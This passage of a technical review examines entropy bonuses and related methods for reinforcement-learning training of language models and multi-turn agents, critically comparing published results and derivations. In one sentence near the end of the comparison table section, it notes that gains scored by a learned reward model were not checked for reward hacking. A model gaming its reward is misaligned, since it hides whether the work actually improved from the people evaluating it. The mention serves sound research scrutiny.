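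There are still good reasons to think that very low entropy hinders learning. Chen and colleagues cite a bound by Shen that limits the size of the policy gradient to twice the policy entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy receives almost no update, whether it has settled on right or wrong answers. Near-identical attempts also slow learning by producing uniform groups. Entropy was associated with variety in Jin and colleagues' data, where its correlation with pass@64 was between +0.46 and +0.59 on three of the five mathematics benchmarks. Low entropy seems to reduce a model's occasional solutions to hard problems more than its average accuracy, and further training would need those solutions.

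Trials of KL-Cov and related methods come closest to directly testing whether entropy limits accuracy, because they raise entropy and then measure accuracy. But each method also changes which tokens the model learns from and how fast. Raising the upper clip prevented the collapse in Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, yet in verl's results it improved Qwen2.5-7B's average by only 0.2 points, against 2.0 for KL-Cov. If entropy alone limited accuracy, keeping it up by either method should have helped about equally. More likely, a collapse stops learning early, and preventing one helps only when the preserved randomness leads to attempts worth learning from.

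## The case for an entropy bonus, and why the plain bonus often fails

An entropy bonus still acts in a uniform group, where a corrected update does nothing because it can only change how a policy learns from rewards. The bonus also acts on every possible next token, whereas clipping and the covariance methods affect only tokens that the policy has sampled. Supporters therefore see the bonus as the more direct way to keep a policy exploring, and theory and experiments in robotics and games back this view. The results are much weaker in language models. For example, Cui and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on the bonus's weight. Several research teams have since tried to explain these weak results and fix the bonus.

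### Why a collapsed policy stops learning

Shen sets out the theoretical case for the bonus, and an explanation of its failure, in two propositions. Both assume that training can adjust the logit of every token in every context separately, which real networks cannot do. In the formulas, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, not the entropy. The policy's entropy is $\mathcal{H}$, added up over all the tokens of a response. The first proposition is the limit on the policy gradient mentioned in the last section, with $V$ as the expected reward:

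$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

The size of the gradient measures how strongly the reward changes the policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between a right option worth 1 and a wrong option worth 0. If it picks each half the time, the gradient's size is 0.354 and the entropy is 0.693 nats. If it picks the right option 99% of the time, the gradient shrinks to 0.014 and the entropy to 0.056. But an agent that picks the wrong option 99% of the time has the same entropy and the same tiny gradient, so the reward alone can hardly correct its mistake. This is the best argument for keeping entropy up by other means.

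The second half of the proposition limits how far a stalled policy can be from optimal. If the gradient has shrunk to $\varepsilon$, the policy's reward on any prompt is at most $\varepsilon/C$ below the best possible, where $C$ is proportional to the probability that the policy produces an optimal response. A stalled policy is therefore guaranteed to be good only if it still produces correct responses fairly often. This guarantee is very weak for long responses. Even if every token of a correct 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.99, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004.

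### What the bonus costs

The second proposition covers training with a bonus. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the size of the gradient of the whole objective, reward plus bonus. The shortfall in reward is then at most

$$\frac{1}{C_\lambda}\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda} \;+\; \lambda H \ln\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}^*|^{1/H}}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the number of optimal responses to the prompt, and $C_\lambda$ is another constant that depends on the policy. The first term is the error that remains because training is unfinished. It shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so a gradient ten times smaller makes it a hundred times smaller. This is the theoretical benefit of the bonus. The second term is a bias that no amount of training removes, because the bonus changes which policy is best.

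With a coefficient of 0.001, responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a single correct response, the bias is

$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 \times \ln 150{,}000 \approx 11.9$$

A correct answer is worth 1, so the proposition promises that the policy will fall short by no more than 11.9 on a scale where it cannot fall short by more than 1. Having many correct responses barely helps. If two tokens were equally good at every position, there would be $2^{1000}$ correct responses and the bias would still be 11.2. To bring it down to 0.1, a developer would need a coefficient of about 0.000008. (Averaging the entropy over tokens changes little, because GRPO divides the reward term by the length of the response too.)

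A bound this loose guarantees nothing useful, but it doesn't show that training must fail. The bound is so large because the last step of Shen's proof allows for a policy that chooses uniformly from the whole vocabulary at every position, which no working model does. One step earlier, the proof bounds the bias by $\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$, using the policy's actual entropy. At a realistic 0.2 nats per token, that gives 0.2 for the same response. This bound is informative, but it still permits a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy. So under the theory a mild bonus could reduce accuracy substantially, but the theory doesn't predict that it will.

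Shen also ran a synthetic test in which a policy without any language model makes a single choice among 100,000 actions. A few actions earn 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. Averaged over 20 runs, with the coefficient tuned for each case, the bonus improved on plain training when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions and gave no gain when there were five or fewer. This supports the idea that a bonus helps little when good actions are rare. Because the test involves only one choice, it can't show how the problem grows with sequence length.

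### Entropy over a reduced vocabulary

Shen's repaired method, AEnt, changes the plain bonus in two ways. At each position, it drops the least probable tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and rewards only the entropy of that smaller distribution. It also adjusts the coefficient during training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen set a target entropy range of 0.15 to 0.24 nats and started the coefficient at 0.002. If the entropy then falls to 0.10, which is 0.05 below the range, the next step adds 0.002 times that gap to the coefficient, raising it from 0.002 to 0.0021. If the entropy rises above the range, the coefficient is reduced in the same way. The coefficient always stays between 0.0006 and 0.009.

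The second change, the self-adjusting coefficient, addresses the instability of a fixed bonus. In the same model, a fixed bonus kept entropy stable at first, but after roughly 175 to 200 steps entropy fluctuated wildly and accuracy levelled off. When Shen ran AEnt with a fixed coefficient, accuracy was similar to the full method's, but entropy rose sharply midway and the responses filled with repeated reasoning. The self-adjusting coefficient therefore seems to keep responses short, and the gain in accuracy presumably comes from the reduced vocabulary.

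It is not clear why that reduction should matter so much. At the main setting, Shen's definition removes the bottom 33% of tokens, leaving about 100,000. This lowers the value in the bias formula only from 11.9 to 11.5. Shen offers no theory for the reduced entropy, and the theory that motivated it does not explain the result.

### Long responses

In the bias formula, length matters more than vocabulary. Going from 100 possible actions to 150,000 multiplies the bias by 2.6, while going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 10. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, give a more concrete reason why length should matter. A bonus raises the probability of each useless token by a negligible amount, but there are more than 100,000 useless tokens. If they receive a total probability of $q$ at every position, the chance of avoiding them all over $T$ tokens is

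$$(1-q)^T$$

With $q = 0.001$, this probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and under 2% for 4,096. The calculation assumes that one stray token ruins the whole response, which is too pessimistic for a model that can correct itself.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on output length. They used MATH and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. At the shortest limits (512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown), coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. At limits of 4,096 tokens or more on MATH, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown with a 512-token limit, even the smallest coefficient no longer helped. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 points at the 32-token limit and by 64.1 points at the 512-token limit, from 64.12% without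 a bonus to almost zero.

A mild bonus did much less damage. With a limit of 8,192 tokens on MATH, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 56.6%, a loss of about one in 140 correct responses. Huang and colleagues varied the token limit rather than the actual length of the responses. A short limit cuts off unfinished answers, so stray tokens may not be the only reason for the change.

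Their fix, trust region entropy, discards far more tokens than AEnt does. One version rewards entropy only between the two most probable tokens. The other uses the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99. If a single token reaches that threshold, the bonus switches off at that position, so the policy can stay certain where it should be. Both versions multiply the entropy by $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ divided by the logarithm of the set's size. For two tokens the factor is about 17, so a nominal coefficient of 0.001 acts on them like 0.017.

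The set has to be small. On Countdown, widening it from two tokens to ten lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 65.0%, and raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%. A bonus that only penalised the probability of the top token did worse than no bonus. It reduced the policy's confidence without favouring any plausible alternative.

### How much the unlikely tokens matter

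Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, also blame the unlikely tokens, but they start from the gradient of the bonus. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability is $-(1+\ln\pi(a))$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, at least $V - 1/\delta$ must have a probability below $\delta$. The sizes of their derivatives therefore add up to at least

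$$\left(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\right)\,|1 + \ln\delta|$$

For Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the sum is about 1.2 million at every position in the response. Hu and colleagues conclude that the bonus acts mostly on tokens with almost no probability.

This is misleading as an account of what training does to the policy. Training adjusts logits, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token hardly changes its probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sum leaves out this effect. The derivative with respect to the logit, given in the section on collapse, includes it. For a token with a probability of one in a hundred million, that derivative is about 0.0000002. If 150,000 tokens all had that probability, their derivatives would add up to 0.028, less than the 0.045 for a single plausible alternative with a probability of 1%. The tail matters when its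 total probability becomes noticeable, which can happen under a strong bonus or over thousands of positions.

An experiment in the same paper is more convincing than the proposition. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with an 8,192-token limit. On AIME 2024 it scored 57.9% with no bonus and 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary. When they restricted the same bonus to the likely tokens, it scored 58.1%. Excluding the unlikely tokens prevented the damage, but the 0.2-point gain over no bonus is too small to be meaningful on a 30-problem test.

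### Variety between responses

Hu and colleagues' own alternative, Info-GRPO, tries to make whole responses differ without making each token more random. For every prompt the policy writes 16 responses. Eight answer the ordinary prompt, and eight answer a version with an added line that tells the model to choose a certain random seed, with a number such as one from 1 to 10. The objective then adds

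$$\lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{ordinary}} - \mathcal{H}_{\text{seeded}}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005,\ \ \alpha = 0.5$$

The policy gets a small bonus for randomness on the ordinary prompt and a larger penalty for randomness when it is given a seed number. It should therefore learn to respond with little randomness to any one seed and to take different approaches for different seeds. If $\alpha = 1$ and the ordinary entropy were computed from the response distribution averaged over all seeds, the bracket would be the mutual information between seed and response, which measures how much knowing the seed reduces uncertainty about the response. After training, users give the model the ordinary prompt.

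On AIME 2024 the same distilled model reached 62.1%, and its entropy fell faster during training than under GRPO. This is hard to reconcile with treating high token entropy as the goal. Both parts of the method seem necessary. Adding the seed numbers without the new objective lowered average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.0% to 42.2%, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowered the distilled model's AIME score to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues did not run a control in which all the seeded prompts carry the same number, so the penalty on randomness might account for part of the gain, and the variety of seeds might contribute less than they suppose.

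### Holding entropy at a target

The remaining approach keeps the plain bonus over the full vocabulary and adjusts only its weight. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. They found it hard to choose a coefficient in advance because the right value depended heavily on the training data. Their rule sets a target entropy of 0.2 nats and starts the coefficient at zero. The coefficient rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target.

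He et al. also drop uniform groups from each batch, so that the bonus does not make up a larger share of the total update. With these measures, the entropy of their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally stayed above 0.2 through all stages of training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily.

The complete recipe raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on two AIME contests and a programming benchmark from 57.8% to 72.8%. That gain is not evidence for the bonus, because the recipe also included filtered data, a higher sampling temperature and a response limit that grew in stages. He and colleagues attribute much of the slower entropy collapse to making only one update per batch. They report that entropy fell faster with several updates per batch, even with an adaptive bonus.

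### What the repairs gain

The table shows accuracy in per cent, as simple averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Shen's experiments and averages over five for target entropy. Hu and colleagues retrained the target-entropy method alongside GRPO, which is a fairer test than the original recipe, but they did not include a fixed bonus in that comparison.

| Repair | Source | Model and test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Repaired bonus |
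|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt | Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt | Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| AEnt | Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Trust region (0.99) | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Trust region (0.99) | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
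| Trust region (0.99) | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Trust region (0.99) | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Info-GRPO | Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 62.1 |
| Target entropy | Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | not tested | 40.4 |
| Target entropy | Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | not tested | 48.0 |
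| Target entropy | Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5 | not tested | 63.5 |

In the first seven rows, the plain bonus changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. It usually does little at a well-chosen weight, and the severe failures come from weights that are too high or responses that are too long. It did speed up training in Shen's tests, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours with the bonus, compared with 57 for GRPO and 35 for AEnt.

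The repaired versions beat the plain bonus in every direct comparison, usually by one to four points. This consistency is the best evidence for them, because the individual results are fragile. Hu and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat training runs, and Shen, and Huang and colleagues, each report a single score per setting. Shen also picked the checkpoint with the highest average on the test benchmarks for each method, which inflates all the scores. Almost all of the target-entropy gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from AMC, where accuracy rose from 66.6% to 81.0%, while the changes on the other four benchmarks roughly cancelled out.

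The target-entropy method also seems unlikely to have improved exploration. Better exploration should have let the model solve more hard problems at least occasionally, which would have raised pass@8. But average pass@8 on the same benchmarks differed from GRPO's by less than half a point on all three models.

The repairs don't clearly beat the corrected updates either. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov scored 58.2% on MATH with the smaller model, practically the same as trust region entropy. On Countdown with the larger model, KL-Cov scored 73.4% and trust region entropy 75.3%. Trust region entropy made its largest relative gains on a third task, where a learned reward model scored general answers for helpfulness. That reward model also supplied the training reward, and Huang and colleagues did not analyse reward hacking, so nobody knows whether the answers improved.

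### Trusting the model's own ranking

AEnt and trust region entropy assume that tokens with very low probability under the model are not worth exploring. Suppose the household agent gives "drawer 1" a probability of 90%, "drawer 2" 9% and "drawer 3" 1%, and the spatula is in drawer 3. Both versions of trust region entropy select only the first two drawers. If the bonus acted alone on the logits until those two were equally likely, drawer 3 would rise only to about 1.7%, so the agent would explore much more than before, but mostly in the wrong places. A bonus on all three drawers, applied the same way, would raise drawer 3 to 33%.

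AEnt is less exposed to this problem because it keeps two thirds of the vocabulary. Shen recognises the risk and suggests discarding more tokens until performance drops. To imitate pre-training, the synthetic test started the optimal actions with higher logits than most others, so it did not cover cases where the model's ranking is wrong.

Going back to the plain bonus does not solve this. The plain bonus can still raise the probability of drawer 3, but that option is at 1%, so the agent would occasionally sample it anyway. The policy will almost never sample an option with a probability of one in a hundred million, and the logit calculation above shows that even a full bonus would barely raise that probability. A coefficient large enough to make the policy sample such an option would also raise the probabilities of thousands of useless ones. Target-entropy control has the same limitation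 because it uses the same bonus. All these methods redistribute probability among actions the model already takes occasionally.

Info-GRPO does not discard tokens, but it too depends on what the model can already do. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained, its average score was only 0.2 points above GRPO's. Responses to AIME 2025 problems varied most in meaning with Info-GRPO, followed by target entropy. These two methods also had the lowest accuracy of the six compared, at 8.8% and 7.5%, against 10.8% for GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, but we would expect this pattern if the model lacked good solutions to explore and the extra variety came mostly from different wrong solutions.

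## The case that multi-turn agents need steady entropy

Nearly all the experiments so far used models that write one response and stop. Several teams that train agents over many turns report a different problem. In their runs entropy also rises, sometimes sharply, and the agent's performance often stalls or collapses when it does. They conclude that developers should keep entropy steady, not merely high. Entropy can still decline, as it does in the runs these teams consider healthy, but it should do so smoothly.

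### Erratic entropy as a warning sign

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models as agents in four environments. Bandit is a single choice between gambles. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid but sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose. WebShop is a simulated online shop. The models had 3 billion parameters for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the other environments. Training included an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001.

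On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed, under both PPO and GRPO. Early in training, the Bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about the options and their likely payoffs, but later it repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this failure the Echo Trap. Both algorithms succeeded on WebShop, probably because the model's existing knowledge of language and shopping was enough to score well from the start.

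With GRPO, entropy declined steadily on Frozen Lake, where the agent learned well, but rose quickly or fluctuated in the bad runs on Bandit and Sokoban. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task could also give an early warning. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not fall until step 90. Spikes in gradient size came last, and runs were unlikely to recover after them.

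Wang and colleagues responded by ranking the tasks at each step by their spread of rewards and training only on those with the widest spread, which extends DAPO's practice of discarding uniform groups. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. Since changing the training data was enough to delay the collapse, the erratic entropy may have been a symptom of training on attempts that provided little learning signal.

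### Tying entropy to its own past

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *EPO*, arguing that swings in entropy hold agents back more than collapse does. (The entropy-flow paper discussed earlier also has a first author named Xu.) Their main test is ScienceWorld, a text version of a school science laboratory where the agent might have to test whether a material conducts electricity. Tasks can take more than 30 turns, and the only reward comes at the end. With ordinary PPO, entropy fluctuated severely and rewards stagnated.

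Their explanation is that one set of parameters controls every turn, so an update that makes early turns more random also makes late turns more random, and no reward arrives in between to correct the drift. They call the result "exploration-exploitation cascade failure". But sharing parameters does not distinguish agents from other language models, since a model that writes a single proof also uses the same parameters for every token. Its entropy can still be low at one position and high at another, because its probabilities depend on the text so far. The long wait for a reward is a more plausible difference.

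Entropy-regularised policy optimisation, or EPO, adds a bonus and a penalty to the usual clipped objective:

$$J_{\mathrm{EPO}} = J_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar h - \alpha\,\beta_k\,\bar P\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average entropy. EPO averages first over the tokens in a turn, then over the turns, then over the trajectories, so a turn of 20 tokens counts as much as a turn of 200. $\bar P$ is the average, taken in the same way, of a penalty on each token's entropy $h$:

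$$P(h) = \max(0,\ \kappa_l M_k - h) + \max(0,\ h - \kappa_r M_k)$$

$M_k$ is the mean policy entropy over all training steps before step $k$, and the bounds $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set a corridor around it. If the past average is 0.5 nats and the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2, the corridor runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Tokens with entropies of 0.9 and 0.1 lie 0.3 above and below the corridor, so each receives a penalty of 0.3, while a token at 0.5 receives none. $M_k$ moves slowly because it covers the whole run. After 100 steps, a new value has a weight of only about 1%.

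The last factor sets how much the penalty counts at each stage of a run with $K$ steps:

$$\beta_k = 1 + e^{-\gamma k / k_{\mathrm{mid}}}, \qquad k_{\mathrm{mid}} = \lfloor K/2 \rfloor$$

With the published setting of $\gamma = 3$, $\beta_k$ starts at 2, falls to 1.05 halfway through training and ends at 1.002, so the penalty is strongest at the beginning and loses about half its weight. Xu and colleagues describe this decline when they introduce the formula, but they contradict it in the abstract, where they write of a transition to "strong stabilization", and in an appendix remark, where they say the penalty grows stronger.

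### Tokens that ought to be certain

An agent must write its commands and the tags around them in an exact format, so a well-trained agent should be almost sure of those tokens. The lower bound would penalise it for that. Suppose training raised the entropy of such a token to 0.4 nats, the lower edge of the corridor in the example, and the token had one plausible alternative. The agent would then write the wrong token about 14% of the time, and a command with five such tokens would be correct less than half the time. $M_k$ averages forced tokens with real decisions, but neither kind should have to stay near the average.

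Xu and colleagues recommend bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, but the settings they list for both benchmarks are 0 and 2. With a lower bound of zero, no token is penalised for being too certain, even if the policy has no randomness at all. In the example, the corridor would run from 0 to 1.0 and neither token would be penalised. The zero lower bound avoids damage to tool syntax, but it also means that the experiments did not test any penalty against collapse.

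Only a weak ceiling on entropy remains. The bonus rewards every extra nat of entropy on every token, and above the ceiling the penalty cancels a fraction $\alpha\beta_k$ of that reward. Xu and colleagues give $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the fraction 20% at the start of training and about 10% by the end. The two terms together therefore still reward more uncertainty on a token that is already far too uncertain. Their convergence proof also requires $\alpha\beta_k$ to stay below 1. As tested, EPO is close to a plain entropy bonus that is slightly weaker for very uncertain tokens.

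The theory does not supply a better reason for the corridor. Xu and colleagues add up how far entropy deviates from a reference value at each turn. They argue that without the corridor the total can grow with the square of the number of turns, and with it only in proportion to the number of turns. The first case assumes that every turn pushes entropy further in the same direction. But a token's entropy cannot fall below zero or exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.9 nats for 150,000 tokens. The deviation at each turn therefore has a fixed limit, and over many turns no policy's total can keep growing faster than in proportion to their number. (Their bound on performance also inherits the large bias term from Shen's.)

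### What EPO gained

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ScienceWorld and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ALFWorld, with three random seeds each. The table shows percentage success rates on familiar task types and on variants the agent had not seen. The average covers the period after a run levelled off, and the peak is the mean of each run's best score.

| Benchmark | Method | Familiar, average | Familiar, peak | Unseen, average | Unseen, peak |
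|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | PPO | 38.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO with EPO | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| ScienceWorld | GRPO | 81.6 | 93.8 | 80.9 | 91.7 |
| ScienceWorld | GRPO with EPO | 83.8 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.8 |
| ALFWorld | PPO | 72.3 | 95.8 | 70.9 | 87.5 |
| ALFWorld | PPO with EPO | 73.4 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| ALFWorld | GRPO | 63.3 | 87.5 | 63.5 | 83.3 |
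| ALFWorld | GRPO with EPO | 75.8 | 91.7 | 75.4 | 89.6 |

EPO's headline gain of 152% is the rise from 38.4% to 96.8% with PPO on ScienceWorld, and much of it comes from a poor baseline. Using GRPO instead of PPO, without any entropy method, raised the same score to 81.6%, about three quarters of the improvement. Adding EPO to GRPO added only 2.2 points. On ALFWorld, EPO barely changed PPO's averages on familiar tasks and lowered one peak score from 95.8% to 85.4%.

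That drop may mean little, because the tests appear to have been small. Every peak in the table is a multiple of 1/48, which is what three seeds with 16 test tasks each would produce. If so, the drop amounts to five tasks out of 48. Peaks also tend to overstate performance, since a run that fluctuates has many chances to score well once.

Another weakness of the ScienceWorld averages is that Xu and colleagues chose the averaging period for each run after seeing where that run levelled off. The period began at step 100 or 105 for PPO, and at step 60 or 70 for PPO with EPO. For one run of GRPO with EPO, they counted only steps 60 to 80 and left out the last third of training. These choices cannot explain a 58-point gap, but they could easily produce a two-point gap. On ALFWorld every average starts at step 125, so the 12.5-point gain with GRPO is more reliable evidence for the method.

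Removing the penalty but keeping the bonus made a large difference on ScienceWorld, where success levelled off at 50% to 60% with PPO and about 60% with GRPO. GRPO averaged 81.6% with no bonus. This fits the finding that a plain bonus tends to do harm in long outputs. It is much harder to explain why a discount of 10% or 20% on the most uncertain tokens would undo that harm, and the formula doesn't predict it. On ALFWorld with PPO, removing the penalty slowed learning but hardly changed the final result.

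The main evidence for the claim about shared parameters is one experiment, which Xu and colleagues describe in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the variant gives early turns of an attempt a larger entropy bonus than late turns. In the appendix, the bonus is larger early in training and smaller later. If the appendix is correct, the experiment did not test varying the bonus by turn. The reported results also conflict. In one place, Xu and colleagues report entropy curves nearly identical to those with a uniform bonus, which would support the claim. In another, they report that entropy at late steps falls too fast, which would mean that adjusting the bonus by turn does have an effect. The variant performed worse in every description, so the advice against tapering the bonus is better supported than the explanation.

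### A cycle of eruptions

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, explain the swings differently. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search tool. They used GRPO and Feng and colleagues' refinement of it. Entropy fell, rose sharply in what they call an eruption, then subsided, and the cycle repeated. Rewards often stagnated or dropped while entropy was rising.

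In the first phase the agent learns the required format. The share of valid actions rises sharply in the early steps and soon levels off. Only attempts that are both well formed and correct earn the reward, so a model that understands the task better than the format gains most by fixing the format. Entropy falls as probability moves from many kinds of malformed attempt to a smaller set of valid ones. The Llama models could not produce valid attempts at first, so Li and colleagues gave them preparatory training on agent data. These models then had a much shorter first phase or almost none, as expected if the first phase consists of learning the format.

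The way GRPO calculates advantages probably speeds up the format learning. In these experiments, the reward was 10 for a success on ALFWorld or WebShop and −0.1 for a format error. If all four attempts in a group fail and one also has a format error, the rewards are (0, 0, 0, −0.1). GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so the malformed attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 however small the penalty is. So while the agent almost never succeeds, format errors are the main source of differences in reward.

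Li and colleagues trace the eruption in entropy to failed attempts that resemble successful ones. An agent that cleans the spatula but puts it on the wrong table writes almost the same text as one that succeeds. Three lemmas connect this resemblance to entropy.

The first lemma concerns the gradients of two attempts, the directions of parameter change that would make each attempt more likely. These gradients overlap more when the attempts have similar hidden states (the model's internal representations of the text so far). When the overlap is positive, training that makes the failed attempt less likely also makes the successful one less likely. The overlap also depends on which tokens the attempts choose. If two attempts reach the same state and pick different drawers that were equally likely, the overlap at that token is negative, and making one choice less likely makes the other more likely.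 Training therefore damages what the attempts have in common, such as the command format or the trip to the sink.

The second lemma adds up these effects over a group. Let $c_j$ be the average overlap between the gradient of attempt $j$ and the gradients of the whole group. The average log-probability of the group's attempts then changes in proportion to

$$\sum_j A_j\,c_j$$

In a group of one success and three failures, the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If every attempt has an overlap of 1, the advantages cancel and the sum is zero. If each failure has an overlap of 1.5 while the success stays at 1, the sum is about −0.87 and the attempts become less likely on average, possibly including the success. An eruption therefore requires both that the attempts resemble one another and that the failed ones overlap with the group more than the successful ones do.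 Li and colleagues observed this difference in overlap in Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop just before an eruption, and it had largely disappeared afterwards. The timing fits their explanation, but a single eruption cannot establish the cause.

The third lemma applies the covariance mechanism from the section on collapse to whole attempts instead of tokens. Entropy rises when the most likely attempts lose probability relative to the others. By this stage the likely attempts are mostly the valid ones, and their average log-probability fell during training in these experiments.

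As entropy rises, the agent's attempts become more varied and interfere less with each other. Successful attempts then regain probability, and entropy falls. But the agent now concentrates on a few successful patterns, so its attempts grow similar again, which recreates the conditions for another sharp rise in entropy.

Li and colleagues also checked what the agents wrote during eruptions. They sampled 1,024 attempts at various points in training and measured the share of sentences repeated within a response and how often a shopping agent selected product attributes that were not on the page. Both faults increased during eruptions under both algorithms, although Li and colleagues plot the increases without giving an average. The faults often outlasted the eruption. An agent that repeats itself but still buys the right product earns the full reward, so training reinforces the repetition along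 with the purchase. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, the reward collapsed to zero after an eruption and training failed.

### Pulling right and wrong attempts apart

Li and colleagues' method, SEAL, adds a small classifier during training to reduce the interference. The classifier uses the hidden state at each token to predict whether the token comes from a successful attempt. Its prediction error is added to the loss, which pushes the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. Developers discard the classifier after training, so the finished agent needs no extra computation to run.

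SEAL smoothed entropy and reduced its spikes. With one run per setting, it raised the success rate in all 16 comparisons across four models, two algorithms and two benchmarks. Fifteen of the gains were between about 1 and 14 percentage points. The other was for Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, where the run without SEAL had failed and the success rate rose from 0% to 79.7%. Li and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with three seeds. The table shows the mean success rate (%) and the reported spread.

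| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ALFWorld | 91.3 ± 2.4 | 94.2 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebShop | 67.1 ± 4.1 | 77.0 ± 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 82.2 ± 2.6 | 83.4 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 77.0 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 1.2 |

Only the Llama gain on WebShop is clearly larger than the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the repeated runs provide no good evidence that SEAL helped. Li and colleagues call the gains stable and reproducible, which is fair for the smaller model but too strong for the larger one.

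Better scores alone would also not confirm that failed attempts interfere with successful ones. Predicting success from hidden states teaches the model which situations tend to end well, and that could help an agent even without such interference. But sentence repetition on WebShop fell with SEAL in both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which fits the idea that smaller entropy eruptions cause fewer lasting bad behaviours.

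### Testing the two explanations against each other

According to Xu and colleagues, small errors in entropy build up from turn to turn because no reward corrects them. According to Li and colleagues, failed attempts drag down successful ones that look similar. A developer who accepts the first explanation would keep entropy near its past values. If the second is right, keeping entropy steady would not fix the underlying problem, and it would be better to help the model tell good attempts from bad ones.

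Large swings in entropy do not seem to require long attempts, although long attempts may make them worse. Li and colleagues saw bursts of entropy even in question answering with search, where an attempt had at most three turns. Wang and colleagues' Bandit task has a single turn, and entropy still became erratic under GRPO. However, that run included an entropy bonus, which can destabilise entropy without multiple turns, as Shen found in mathematics. If the swings came from errors building up between turns, the number of turns should matter a great deal, so these results favour the interference explanation. They also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that the cycle is peculiar to agents, since attempts can resemble one another in any task with a narrow format.

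Sokoban would suit a direct test. The whole puzzle is visible from the start and every move has a predictable result, so an agent can enter its moves one per turn or all in a single turn without losing information. Researchers could train agents both ways, with and without SEAL, and record entropy and the gradient overlap of failed attempts throughout. If the swings in entropy come from errors that build up between turns, they should appear mainly in the version with many turns, and SEAL should make little difference. If they come from interference, they should follow high overlap in both versions and shrink when SEAL lowers that overlap. The experiment would need a control in which the classifier learns random labels, to check whether any extra loss term would steady training. It would also need several runs of each version, because the WebShop results varied so much.

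### Agents whose entropy simply collapses
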